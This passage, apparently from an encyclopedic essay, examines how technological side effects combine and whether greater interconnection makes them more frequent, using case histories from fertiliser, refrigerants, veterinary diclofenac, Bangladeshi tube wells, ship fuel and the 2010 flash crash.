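# Interacting side effects of technology, and whether greater connection makes them more frequent

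## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People adopt a technology for one purpose but also get its other effects. Some of these side effects are welcome. For example, people take aspirin for pain, but it also helps prevent heart attacks. Most writing on the subject is about harmful side effects, and much of it is about how several of them interact.

A remedy chain is a sequence in which the fix for one side effect causes another that needs its own fix. Livestock farming offers a short example. Farmers crowd animals together to produce cheap meat, but crowding spreads disease, so they give the animals antibiotics. The drugs kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Some of these reach people, whose doctors then have to find another drug. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, writes in a 2024 article on the idea of progress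 that farm antibiotics also have the unintended effects of reducing the variety of microbes in nature and disrupting how pollinating insects learn and forage.

Many writers hold that harmful combinations of side effects become more frequent as technologies, economies and ecosystems grow more connected. Others answer that people learn from failures, and separate systems and add spare capacity fast enough to keep up, or that there isn't enough evidence in the existing records to settle the matter. The question has become more pressing as companies connect AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction at each step) to software that other people and firms depend on. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "more frequent".

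### Unanticipated and unintended effects

The usual starting point is a 1936 essay by the American sociologist Robert Merton, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton gave five reasons why deliberate action so regularly has unforeseen results. The first is ignorance, since nobody can know everything that bears on a decision. The second is error, often from repeating what worked before in a situation that has since changed. The third, which Merton called immediate interest, is wanting the immediate result so much that one does not consider later ones. The fourth is holding basic values that require an action whatever its consequences. The fifth is the self-defeating prediction, where people hear a forecast and act on it in a way that makes it false.

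Merton was writing about social action in general, but his points about ignorance and error apply closely to combinations of technologies. Someone has to know about both technologies to foresee that they will interact, and people who understand animal housing seldom understand bacterial genetics. A habit that was harmless while a system stood alone can become an error once the system is linked to others. Self-defeating predictions make the claim harder to test. If engineers heed a warning and repair the weak point, no disaster is recorded, and a later reader cannot tell from the record whether the warning was wrong or useful. Despite these problems, Merton rejected any blanket verdict for or against planning.

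Later writers have mostly said "unintended" where Merton said "unanticipated", which changes the meaning. An unanticipated effect is one that nobody foresaw, whereas people may foresee an unintended effect without aiming for it. Nobody intended antibiotic resistance, but Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of it in his 1945 Nobel lecture.

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, draw the same distinction for computing, and repeat Parvin and Pollock's complaint that loose talk of "unintended consequences" lets people disown harms they could easily have foreseen. The 20 computer scientists they interviewed, from ten North American institutions, generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work but rarely did so. They had no set method for it, and academia rewarded fast progress and publication. These reasons are similar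 to Merton's ignorance and immediate interest. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common the neglect is, but they make it unsafe to assume that an effect nobody mentioned beforehand was unforeseeable.

### Four ways side effects combine

The links in a remedy chain are connected by people's decisions to adopt each remedy. For example, farmers would have had much less reason to buy the antibiotics without the disease in the sheds. Years may pass between one link and the next.

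Effects can also multiply, when two exposures together do more harm than the sum of what each does alone. Some invented figures make the test clear. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 people fall ill in a year if they meet neither of two chemicals, 30 if they meet only chemical A, and 40 if they meet only chemical B. Chemical A then adds 20 cases and chemical B adds 30. If the two harms merely add up, 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 of every 10,000 people who meet both will fall ill. If 120 of them fall ill, the surplus of 60 is the interaction. As a formula, with R for the number of cases per 10,000 people:

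interaction = R(both) − R(A only) − R(B only) + R(neither) = 120 − 30 − 40 + 10 = 60

The same figures can also be compared as ratios. Chemical A triples the risk and chemical B quadruples it, and 3 × 4 × 10 is exactly 120, so on a ratio scale there is no excess to explain. Both descriptions are legitimate, but the sum is the better baseline for counting harm, because the 60 additional patients are ill whichever scale is used.

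The example also shows one simple way that connection can matter. In a population of a million where 1% of people are exposed to both chemicals, the interaction causes 60 cases a year. If trade and changing habits raise that overlap to 20%, it causes 1,200, although the chemistry has not changed. The Consilience Project says no test can tell what hundreds of carcinogens do together in one body when each is at or below its legal limit. This is a fair worry, but it doesn't distinguish cumulative harm from interaction. Many small doses can add up to a dangerous total without interacting, and only harm beyond the sum of their separate effects counts as an interaction.

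Many parts can fail at once from a common cause, such as a component or supplier they all depend on or an event that hits them all. When the Galaxy 4 communications satellite failed in 1998, most of the pagers in the United States stopped working, though nothing was wrong with the pagers. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* cites that failure and California's prolonged power crisis as evidence that trouble in one infrastructure affects others directly and indirectly.

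In a cascade, a failure spreads because each failing part overloads or disables others. Erisman and colleagues give the example of floods in Thailand that closed factories and led to a worldwide shortage of hard disks. They describe climate, energy, food, water and economies as tightly coupled, which in engineering means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have little time or slack to stop a failure. *Controlling Cascading Failure* separates the direct effects of an outage, which planners can often estimate, from the indirect ones, in which other services falter "through no malfunction of their own".

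A cascade and a common cause can look alike, since in both many things stop at about the same time. They differ in what would have helped. A computer maker with six months' stock of hard disks could have kept production going through the Thai floods. When pagers stopped working in 1998, people needed a second satellite, and spare pagers would not have helped.

Real events often mix the forms. Lewis and Petit, who study infrastructure, write about "cascading and escalating failures". In an escalating failure, one outage makes a separate one worse, so the effects multiply as they do with the chemicals. For example, a blocked road can keep repair crews from reaching a broken power line.

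### The claim in its holders' words

The Consilience Project's *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (2022) states the claim most generally. It says that many technologies "co-evolve to form distinct technology ecosystems with emergent and highly complex ...". An emergent effect belongs to the whole system and can't be found by examining the parts one at a time. The light bulb, for instance, developed together with lamps, power lines, transformers and power stations, and is of little use without them. The car changed where people built their towns, how they got food and work, and what air they breathed. In the 2024 article, the group adds that side effects grow with the power and reach of technology, and that a more interconnected civilisation develops "a complex web of dependencies that makes it more fragile".

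Very little of this is about frequency. Complexity and fragility concern how harm arises and how bad it could get. As the 2024 article describes them, the cases near its start (lead in petrol, asbestos, thalidomide) are harms from single products. They are good evidence that side effects can be enormous and slow to come to light, but the harms don't depend on technologies interacting. The article's long list of effects of synthetic fertiliser is more relevant, since it includes new problems that arise when several side effects combine.

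Dirk Helbing (2011), who studies complex social systems, made a more definite version of the claim in *FuturICT*, a proposal for a large European research programme. His list of the traits of strongly connected systems includes "Extreme events occur more often and can impact the whole system." He also wrote that unwanted side effects are typical of such systems, and that competition for scarce resources removes their redundancy, meaning the duplicate parts and spare capacity that would absorb a shock. He contrasted a previous world of weak and mostly local interactions with a new, strongly connected one in which extreme events are common.

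The argument is that strongly connected systems have more extreme events than weakly connected ones, and that the world has moved from weak connection to strong. Someone who accepts both premises can still doubt that extreme events have become more frequent, because other things changed over the same period. For instance, engineers got better at testing, and governments set up regulators. The sociologist Charles Perrow's earlier theory has the same gap. It holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, but that doesn't show that accidents have become more frequent over time.

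Helbing was more guarded elsewhere. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery by Formulating Grand Scientific Challenges* (2012) lists as open questions how far network interdependencies create new forms of risk and how to measure such risks. A year later, in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, Helbing wrote that man-made systems "can become unstable" as their complexity and the strength of their interactions increase, even when skilled people with all the data are in charge and no shock arrives from outside. A mathematical model can support the claim that such instability is possible, but only a record of events can show how often it happens.

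Such records are scarce, so some researchers use expert opinion instead. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) starts from the premise that links between infrastructures can make services more efficient but also expose the linked systems as a whole to cascades. Its model uses experts' estimates of how likely each of a set of global risks is, how strongly it influences the others and how much damage it would do. Such estimates are a reasonable starting point where no records exist, but they are weak evidence of a trend because they would also rise if the experts had simply become more worried.

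### Four meanings of "more frequent"

The claim that harmful interactions are becoming more frequent may mean that the number each year is rising, that the rate per flight, per patient or per some other unit of use is rising, or that interactions make up a larger share of all failures. It may also mean that the worst cases are getting larger, which is not strictly a matter of frequency but is often what people fear most.

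These can come apart, as they do in the following invented payment network.

| | Earlier decade | Later decade |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failures of all kinds | 100 | 400 |
| Failures due to interactions | 10 | 60 |
| Interaction failures per million payments | 10 | 6 |
| Interactions as a share of all failures | 10% | 15% |
| Customers cut off in the worst failure | 1,000 | 50,000 |

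The network has six times as many interaction failures in the later decade, but any single payment is less likely to be affected by one. Interaction failures make up a larger share of all failures because engineers reduced ordinary faults faster, from 90 per million payments to 34. The worst failure is also fifty times as large. Two people could therefore disagree about this network while both using correct figures.

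Which figure matters depends on who is using it. A customer should look at the rate. A repair team has to deal with every failure, so its workload depends on the number of failures. A government that must keep the country running cares most about the worst case, and might accept a higher rate of small failures to avoid it.

The choice of denominator (the amount of use that harm is divided by) can reverse a conclusion. The Australian state of Victoria made bicycle helmets compulsory in 1990. Head injuries fell, but so did the number of young people cycling, and some researchers think the risk of death or serious injury per cyclist rose. The Consilience Project uses a count when it argues that about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. The world's population has grown from roughly one billion to more than eight billion since then, so the same count means the share has fallen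 to about an eighth of what it was. Erisman and colleagues report that yearly economic losses from environmental disasters rose from about $20 billion in 1980 to $150 billion in 2012, but they also say that the exposure of people and property was increasing. More buildings in the path of a flood mean larger losses, even if the floods and the links between systems don't change.

It is not obvious whether the rate of harmful interactions should be measured per pair of technologies or per technology. Ten technologies make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If the same small fraction of pairs is harmful throughout, the number of harmful pairs grows 110-fold while the number of technologies grows tenfold. The rate per pair stays the same, but the rate per technology rises elevenfold. The rate per technology is closer to what people living among those technologies would notice, provided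 they encounter most of the pairs, which they would not in a system divided into separate parts.

The events themselves are hard to count too. Reporting bias is a change in the record caused by better or worse recording rather than by the events. When a regulator makes reporting compulsory, or investigators learn to look for interactions, the recorded number jumps even if the actual number stays the same. The recorded share of failures due to interactions is especially prone to this bias because it depends on how investigators classify each case. An investigator who stops at the first broken part will write "component failure" where a more patient colleague would find that two systems had interfered with each other. Lag has the opposite effect, because some harms take decades to come to light and the most recent years therefore look safer than they were.

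Very large failures are the hardest to overlook, so the record of worst cases is more complete than the other records, but it is also the shortest. The largest of four hundred failures will usually be larger than the largest of one hundred, even if each failure has the same risk of being large. A new worst case therefore does not by itself show that the system has changed.

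## Case histories from chemicals, farming and public health

In most of the commonly cited cases of technological side effects, years or decades passed before anyone recognised the harm. Researchers have since had time to work out what happened, so the mechanisms are often well understood. The cases differ in how the harm arose. In some, each remedy created the need for another. In others, a single product had an effect nobody had tested for, and links between systems had little to do with the harm.

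### Synthetic fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen, but most can't use the nitrogen gas in the air. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia, and in 1913 the company BASF opened the first factory to do this on a large scale. Farmers began buying large amounts of the resulting fertiliser only after 1945. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this fertiliser fed almost half the people then alive.

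By the same group's figures, farms used about 100 million tonnes of factory-made nitrogen in 2005, but people ate only about 17 million tonnes of it in crops, meat and dairy products. Rain washes some of the rest into rivers as nitrate, which feeds algae in coastal water. When the algae die and sink, the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen near the bottom. Fish swim away and slower animals suffocate, leaving what biologists call a dead zone.

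The best-known dead zone lies in the Gulf of Mexico, off the mouth of the Mississippi, which drains about 40% of the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii. Scientists first recorded low oxygen there in the early 1970s and began regular mapping in 1985. In 2017 the zone covered nearly 23,000 square kilometres, the largest area they have measured. Robert Diaz and Rutger Rosenberg counted more than 400 dead zones worldwide in 2008 and found that the number had roughly doubled every decade since the 1960s, though some of that growth must come from more people looking for them.

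Soil bacteria also turn part of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, which warms the climate about 270 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Nitrous oxide also damages the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

The American biologist Barry Commoner was warning about fertiliser in rivers by the late 1960s, about fifty-five years after the first factory opened but only about twenty after heavy use began. In 1976 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen calculated fertiliser's possible effect on ozone. The harm since then has been anticipated, though unintended. American officials set a target in 2001 of shrinking the Gulf's dead zone to 5,000 square kilometres by 2015, and later moved the date to 2035.

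Some of these effects do interact. James Elser and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments in 2007 and found that nitrogen and phosphorus together made algae and plants grow more than the sum of what each did alone. Farms and sewage works supply both. But the growth of connections explains little of the rest. The Mississippi already linked Iowa's fields to the Gulf before anyone made ammonia in a factory, but it later carried more nitrogen. One economic link did matter. Once fertiliser was cheap, crop farmers no longer needed manure, so livestock could move to large specialised sites where manure became waste.

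### Refrigerants

The Consilience Project opens its article on progress with Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who proposed adding lead to petrol in 1921. Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are all poisonous, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Midgley and two colleagues found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which neither burn nor poison people, could replace these refrigerants. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and insulating foam as well.

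CFCs are stable enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, about forty-four years after CFCs went on sale. A few years earlier James Lovelock, who first measured the gases in the open air, had judged that they posed no conceivable hazard. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production.

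Industry moved to hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. This time the side effect was expected. Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs trap heat, and governments listed HFCs among the gases to limit in the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997, when their use was still fairly small. In 2016 countries adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits them to cutting HFCs by 80% or more over about three decades. United Nations scientists expect the amendment to avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

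This is the clearest remedy chain of the five, and it may continue. Some of the newest refrigerants break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, a persistent chemical that many scientists class with the "forever chemicals". Some manufacturers have instead gone back to ammonia, or to propane, which is flammable.

A chain of this kind can still lead to improvement. Weight for weight, the HFC that replaced the main refrigerator CFC warms the climate roughly a seventh as much and does not harm ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent more than 400 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born before 2100. People also kept safe refrigeration for food and vaccines. The delay between adopting a chemical and recognizing its side effects shrank from four decades to nothing, as one would expect if people were learning.

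Connectivity contributed little at any step. Each gas's effect followed from its own chemistry, and the harm was global because air mixes. The fertiliser and refrigerant cases do interact in the stratosphere, where nitrous oxide is now the most important ozone-destroying gas that people still emit. The nitrogen compounds it forms also lock up some of the chlorine from CFCs, so in parts of the stratosphere the two pollutants together destroy less ozone than the sum of their separate effects. Few writers collect examples of interactions that reduce harm.

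### Diclofenac and India's vultures

The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy introduced diclofenac, a common painkiller, in 1973. After its patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian firms began to sell cheap copies, and from 1994 farmers gave it to sick cattle. The drug did not harm cattle or people. But when a treated animal died, traces of the drug remained in its carcass, and vultures that ate the meat developed kidney failure and died within weeks.

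India may have had more than 50 million vultures, and over 95% of them disappeared within a few years. In 1996 observers at Keoladeo National Park near Delhi found only half of the 353 nesting pairs recorded there in 1984. People suspected a new disease, pesticides, or deliberate poisoning by Western countries. In 2004 researchers traced the deaths to a drug that farmers had started using ten years earlier. No one is known to have foreseen this effect.

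Vultures can strip a cow's carcass in about forty minutes. Without them, meat rotted in the open or went into rivers, and dogs and rats, which carry rabies and other diseases, ate much of what was left. Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, tried to measure how this affected people. Nobody had counted vultures by district before the collapse, so the economists used maps of where the three affected species could live. They compared how death rates changed after 1994 between districts that suited vultures and districts that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that death rates in both groups would have followed the same trend without the collapse, as they had from 1988 to 1993.

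In the simplest comparison, the vulture districts had 1.26 additional deaths a year per 1,000 people in 2000–2005, against a national baseline of 10.2. Part of this could be reporting bias, since India's registers missed about half of all deaths and clerks in the vulture districts may have become more thorough. The economists therefore allowed each state its own trend, which lowered the estimate to 0.48 deaths per 1,000, or 4.7% of the baseline. They prefer this figure, whose standard error of 0.16 gives a range of roughly 1.6% to 7.8%.

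From it they calculate 104,386 additional deaths a year and, at $665,000 per life, a loss of $69.4 billion a year. Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024) uses the rough five-year total in its title. The total is less certain than the direction of the effect. When Frank and Sudarshan used a larger sample of 324 districts with gaps in their records, the estimate with state trends fell to 0.26 and was no longer clearly different from zero, although in urban areas it stayed at 0.65. Other evidence supports the mechanism. EPIC India's *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, a summary of the research, reports more dogs in the vulture districts, a sharp rise in rabies vaccine sales and dirtier water.

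The same data allow a direct test of interaction, because losing vultures should matter most where there are many carcasses. The baseline is districts that had few livestock and few vultures to lose. Compared with the change there, deaths per 1,000 rose by 0.49 more in districts with vultures but few livestock, by 0.05 more in districts with livestock but few vultures, and by 1.14 more in districts with many of both. The two separate effects add up to 0.54, so the remaining 0.60 is the interaction, calculated as in the example of the two chemicals. This estimate is fragile. When the economists compared districts only with others in the same state and year, it fell to 0.18, with a standard error of 0.28.

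Connection contributed more to the harm in this case than in any of the other four. The harm spread from a drug market to cattle, vultures, dogs and rivers, and then to people, much like a cascade. Cheap copies of diclofenac also reached farms across the whole subcontinent at about the same time, making the drug a cause common to the deaths of three species. Custom mattered too, since India left an unusual number of carcasses to scavengers because Hindus do not eat cows and Muslims do not eat animals that died without being slaughtered.

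Diclofenac relieved pain in cattle and let their owners get more work and milk from them, but nobody seems to have measured this benefit. Another painkiller, meloxicam, treats cattle and is safe for vultures, so farmers could keep the benefit without harming the birds. The government banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, but farmers kept using doses made for people, and some switched to aceclofenac, a related drug that cattle convert into diclofenac. Anthropocene Magazine reported in 2024 that the bans had come to cover more painkillers, but that pharmacies still sold the banned drugs and vulture numbers remained very low.

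### Tube wells in Bangladesh

A tube well is a narrow pipe sunk into the ground with a hand pump on top. From the 1970s, UNICEF and the government of Bangladesh installed many of them because pond water was giving children fatal diarrhoea. Private owners later added millions more. By the 1990s there were about 8.6 million wells, and at least 94% of rural people had switched to them from surface water.

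Many of the wells drew on groundwater that contains natural arsenic, which has no taste or smell and causes skin lesions after about ten years of exposure and cancers after twenty or more. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) called this the largest poisoning of a population in history and estimated that 35 to 77 million people were at risk. That range covers everyone in the affected regions, including people who did not drink from a contaminated well. A 1998 British survey found that 35% of samples exceeded Bangladesh's limit of 50 micrograms per litre, and estimated that about 21 million people were drinking such water.

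The courts had to consider whether anyone should have foreseen the harm from arsenic. The British Geological Survey tested Bangladeshi groundwater in 1992 without looking for arsenic, and a villager sued its parent body. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, threw the claim out in 2006 because no one had asked the surveyors whether the water was fit to drink. According to the summary of the judgment on InforMEA, a database of environmental law, no one thought of testing the wells for arsenic until at least 1993. But a solicitor for the claimants had told Times Higher Education that some scientists voiced suspicions in the late 1980s. That is easy to believe, because Smith and colleagues recount that the dermatologist K. C. Saha in Calcutta found the first cases in neighbouring West Bengal in 1983, traced them to tube wells, and had seen patients from Bangladesh by 1987, years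 before the authorities there acted.

In 1999 the government began testing some five million wells. Workers painted the wells with too much arsenic red and the others green, and told people to stop drinking from the red ones. About a fifth of the population switched to another water source. Some went to deep wells, which are usually free of arsenic but further from home, and others went back to ponds.

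The economists Erica Field, Rachel Glennerster and Reshmaan Hussam studied what this did to children in the first version of *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (2011). Arsenic levels vary so much over short distances that most contaminated wells have a safe one within 100 metres, so families in the same village had their wells painted red or green more or less by chance. After 2000, infant and child mortality was 27% higher in households with contaminated wells. Before 2000, the two groups had been almost identical.

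The later version, *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019), covers 12,277 children in the Barisal district and reports a larger effect. Deaths before the age of five rose by 5.2 percentage points, or 46%. Deaths before the age of one rose by 1.9 points, or 48%, but the standard error was 1.2 points, so this rise could be due to chance. The result for under-fives is firmer, and a check with a false cut-off also supports it. Among families who had all been told to stop using their wells, those whose wells had more arsenic did no worse than those whose wells had less.

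The economists blame dirtier water, both from ponds and from wells so far away that families store the water at home. If they are right, a deep well nearby should protect children, and in Barisal it reduced the harm. But the 2011 version also used a national survey, in which the harm was just as large where deep wells were available. Distance may explain the difference, since a well in the village can still be a long walk away.

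The evidence on adults conflicts. Buchmann and colleagues found no sign that drinking from the contaminated wells had shortened adults' lives before 2000, but they found a 27% higher risk of dying in those households afterwards. They suggested letting young children, at least, go on drinking from shallow wells where there was no equally clean alternative. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) describes a study in which researchers repeatedly tested the urine of nearly 12,000 adults in another district, Araihazar, between 2000 and 2018. People whose arsenic fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as those whose levels stayed high.

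The second study deserves more weight on adults because it measured each person's exposure over two decades, whereas the first relied on families' memories of when parents had died and obtained these from only 53% of households. Most wells were also no more than about twenty years old in 2000, too recent for many of the cancers to have appeared. The Araihazar study adjusted for education, smoking and body weight, but people who found cleaner water may still have been better off in other ways. Both findings could well be true, because a switch to dirty water could kill children soon afterwards, while adults could benefit from a switch to clean water over the following decades.

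This is a remedy chain with three links, from ponds to wells to the red paint, and the last link sent some families back to the ponds. The rise in a child's risk of death after losing a well suggests that having one had lowered the risk by a similar amount. Connectivity had almost no part in the harm, since no well poisoned another. The same well design was used millions of times, and the standard list of tests left out arsenic everywhere. *Study identifies better, cheaper ways to stem arsenic poisoning in Bangladesh* (2019) reported that some 40 million people were still drinking water with unsafe levels of arsenic.

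### Low-sulphur ship fuel

Ships used to burn heavy oil rich in sulphur, and the exhaust formed fine particles that damage people's hearts and lungs. On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, cut the limit on sulphur in fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Ships' emissions of sulphur dioxide fell by about 80%.

The particles had also been cooling the planet. They reflect some sunlight, and they brighten clouds over the sea by giving droplets more surfaces to form on. Scientists knew this well before the rule took effect. Mikhail Sofiev and colleagues calculated in 2018 that the cleaner fuel would reduce premature deaths from ship pollution from about 400,000 a year to 250,000, and would remove most of the cooling from ships' particles. The lag was therefore negative, and the regulators went ahead although the side effect was already known.

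Researchers disagree about the size of this effect, which they express as forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. In *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, Jordan and Henry used a British climate model to estimate a forcing of 0.139 watts per square metre, mostly from changes to clouds. Table.Media's *Clean ships heat up the atmosphere* (2023) reports an estimate by the climate news site Carbon Brief of 0.05°C of additional warming by 2050, about as much as two more years of greenhouse gas emissions would cause.

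Tianle Yuan and colleagues drew far more attention in 2024 when they estimated a forcing of 0.2 and claimed that the new fuel could double the rate of warming this decade. India Seatrade News reprinted the claim. Critics replied through the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists. They pointed out that 0.2 was an average over the oceans alone, which made it consistent with other estimates of about 0.1 for the whole globe. One critic thought that the comparison with the record heat of 2023 probably counted some of the warming twice.

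Clean Air Fund's *Cutting shipping emissions and global warming* gives the published range as 0.08 to 0.5. The highest estimate comes from James Hansen's group, which thinks the rule may have contributed to the temperature spikes of 2023 and 2024. In *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026) varied what models assume about the sulphur as it leaves the funnel, such as how much has already turned into particles and how large these are. They concluded that earlier studies, which agree on about 0.1, may have set the forcing too low. For now, the best estimate seems to be somewhat above 0.1, with 0.5 an outlier.

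Ship fuel had two side effects that partly masked each other, warming from carbon dioxide and cooling from sulphur, so cutting sulphur to clean the air exposed some of the warming. The two effects roughly add up, with opposite signs, so this is not an interaction in the strict sense. Connection mattered mainly through timing, because one rule changed the world's fleet at once, whereas separate national rules would have spread the loss of cooling over years. The remedy can also pollute the sea, because ships may keep burning high-sulphur oil if they wash their exhaust with a device called a scrubber, and many scrubbers discharge the acidic washwater overboard. *Health and air pollution benefits of a global 0.1% fuel sulfur limit* (2025), from the ICCT, a research group on clean transport, models a still stricter limit and treats wider use of scrubbers as one way ships might meet it.

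### Revenge effects and the case against reform

The American historian Edward Tenner called such outcomes "revenge effects" in the 1996 book *Why Things Bite Back*. The term is narrower than "side effect". Hair loss from a cancer drug is a side effect, but a second cancer as deadly as the first is a revenge effect, because it defeats the drug's purpose. Tenner argues that revenge effects arise because devices interact with people and surroundings in ways their designers did not foresee, and that the outcome depends more on the whole system than on the device. Air conditioning on underground trains, for instance, cools the carriages but heats the platforms.

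Few of the five cases fit this definition. Diclofenac did cure cattle, and CFCs did make refrigerators safe. The tube wells come closer, since people dug them to provide safe water, but the water poisoned some of those who drank it. The red paint fits best, at least for families whose children died because of a campaign meant to protect health.

Tenner's other main idea fits more of these cases. Tenner argued that technology has been good at removing sudden, obvious dangers but often replaces them with slow, diffuse ones that need constant attention. For example, the danger from leaking refrigerators gave way to a thinning ozone layer, and infant diarrhoea gave way to cancers decades later. A slow harm spread over millions of people may never be recorded as an event, so a society that replaces accidents with chronic damage will seem to have fewer failures. Tenner did not oppose technology,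 and also collected cases in which disasters led to lasting improvements in safety.

The economist Albert Hirschman had already warned about how people use stories like these to oppose reform. *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) showed that opponents of the French Revolution, of votes for all men and of the welfare state had each argued that the reform would do the opposite of what was intended. Hirschman called this the perversity thesis. He thought that perverse effects do happen, but much less often than such critics say, and that many unintended effects are welcome or mixed. The argument is popular because it is neat and lets people oppose a reform while claiming to share its aims.

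In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. This was plausible, but when Alma Cohen and Liran Einav examined American seat-belt laws in 2003, they found that belts saved lives, with little sign that drivers had become more reckless.

Hirschman's point applies fairly strongly to the tube-well study. The study's lesson is that the deep well should be built before the shallow one is painted red, but someone could cite it against health campaigns in general. The ship-fuel rule could be misused in the same way. If Sofiev's forecast was about right, cleaner fuel prevents some 150,000 deaths a year, and a few hundredths of a degree of warming is a poor reason to give that up. Hirschman added that reformers have a stock argument too, that disaster will follow unless people act at once. Writers who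 hold that side effects are multiplying out of control sometimes rely on both the reformers' argument and their opponents'.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

All five histories were chosen because something went wrong. They prove that a remedy can create a need for another remedy, and that the loss of a bird population can cause human deaths. They can't show how often such things happen, because nobody has drawn up a matching list of technologies and remedies that caused no serious trouble. Books about unintended consequences rarely include such cases. Iodised salt, for example, has prevented goitre for a century with little harm from side effects. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and most countries then stopped vaccinating against it, which ended that chain of remedies and side effects.

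Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of the 1,000 important technologies adopted in one period turn out badly, and 200 of the 10,000 adopted in a later period do. The number of failures has quadrupled, but the rate has fallen from 5% to 2%. A writer who picks the ten most striking failures from each period will produce two equally alarming chapters, and the reader can't detect either change from them.

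The Consilience Project argues that thalidomide and asbestos "aren't outliers", and that their harm was merely easier to trace than most. In its view, people misjudge the full effects of a new technology more often than not. Harm can indeed be hard to trace, since the arsenic poisoning and the vulture deaths both went unexplained for years, and other products now in use may be doing damage that no one has connected with them. But undetected harms can't show how often new technologies do damage either, and an argument that treats the known cases as typical and the missing ones as hidden would fit any record. The project's article also mentions 279 million known chemical substances, but most of those have never left a laboratory. About 350,000 are registered for commercial use, and for most of these there is too little safety data to tell whether they are harmful.

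A fair test would choose technologies before anyone knew how they turned out, and follow all of them. Drug regulators come closest to doing this, including for medicines that interact in one patient. The record of official early warnings is, like the cases above, a collection of hazards that proved real. Two of those cases include careful comparisons, one between vulture districts and other districts, and one between red wells and green wells. Both measure the harm per person that followed from a single event, but a rate of harmful surprises would have to be measured per technology.

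## Case histories from markets, power grids and computer networks

In the slow cases, the harm mostly travelled through air, water and food, routes that existed before the technologies did. In the four cases below, it travelled through links that engineers built: trading programs that respond to each other's prices, software that updates itself, a shared power grid and a national data network. Each failure spread within minutes or hours, and computers logged much of it as it happened. Connection contributed far more to these failures than to dead zones or poisoned wells, though not always by causing interactions.

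### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Traders in American markets were already nervous that afternoon because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The sale would protect the company if the shares it held lost value. On 30 September 2010, staff of the two market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their account of what followed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined the trading records.

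The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This is a reasonable way to sell a large amount without swamping a market, as long as heavy trading means there are many buyers, but that day it didn't. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) describes this "hot potato" trading as generating a lot of volume but little net buying. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using methods that also took account of price and time.

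Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market. They bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, or funds that held them. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the number of waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level.

At that second the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes they rose by 6.4%. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. According to the exchange, it sold more than half of its contracts during the recovery. This is good evidence of an interaction, because the same selling did little harm once the other traders stopped reacting to it as they had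 before.

There was a second crisis in individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy had separately set their systems to pause when prices moved too far. This protected each firm but left some shares with almost no buyers. The pauses therefore helped to cause the crisis in shares, although a pause that applied to everyone had ended the one in futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

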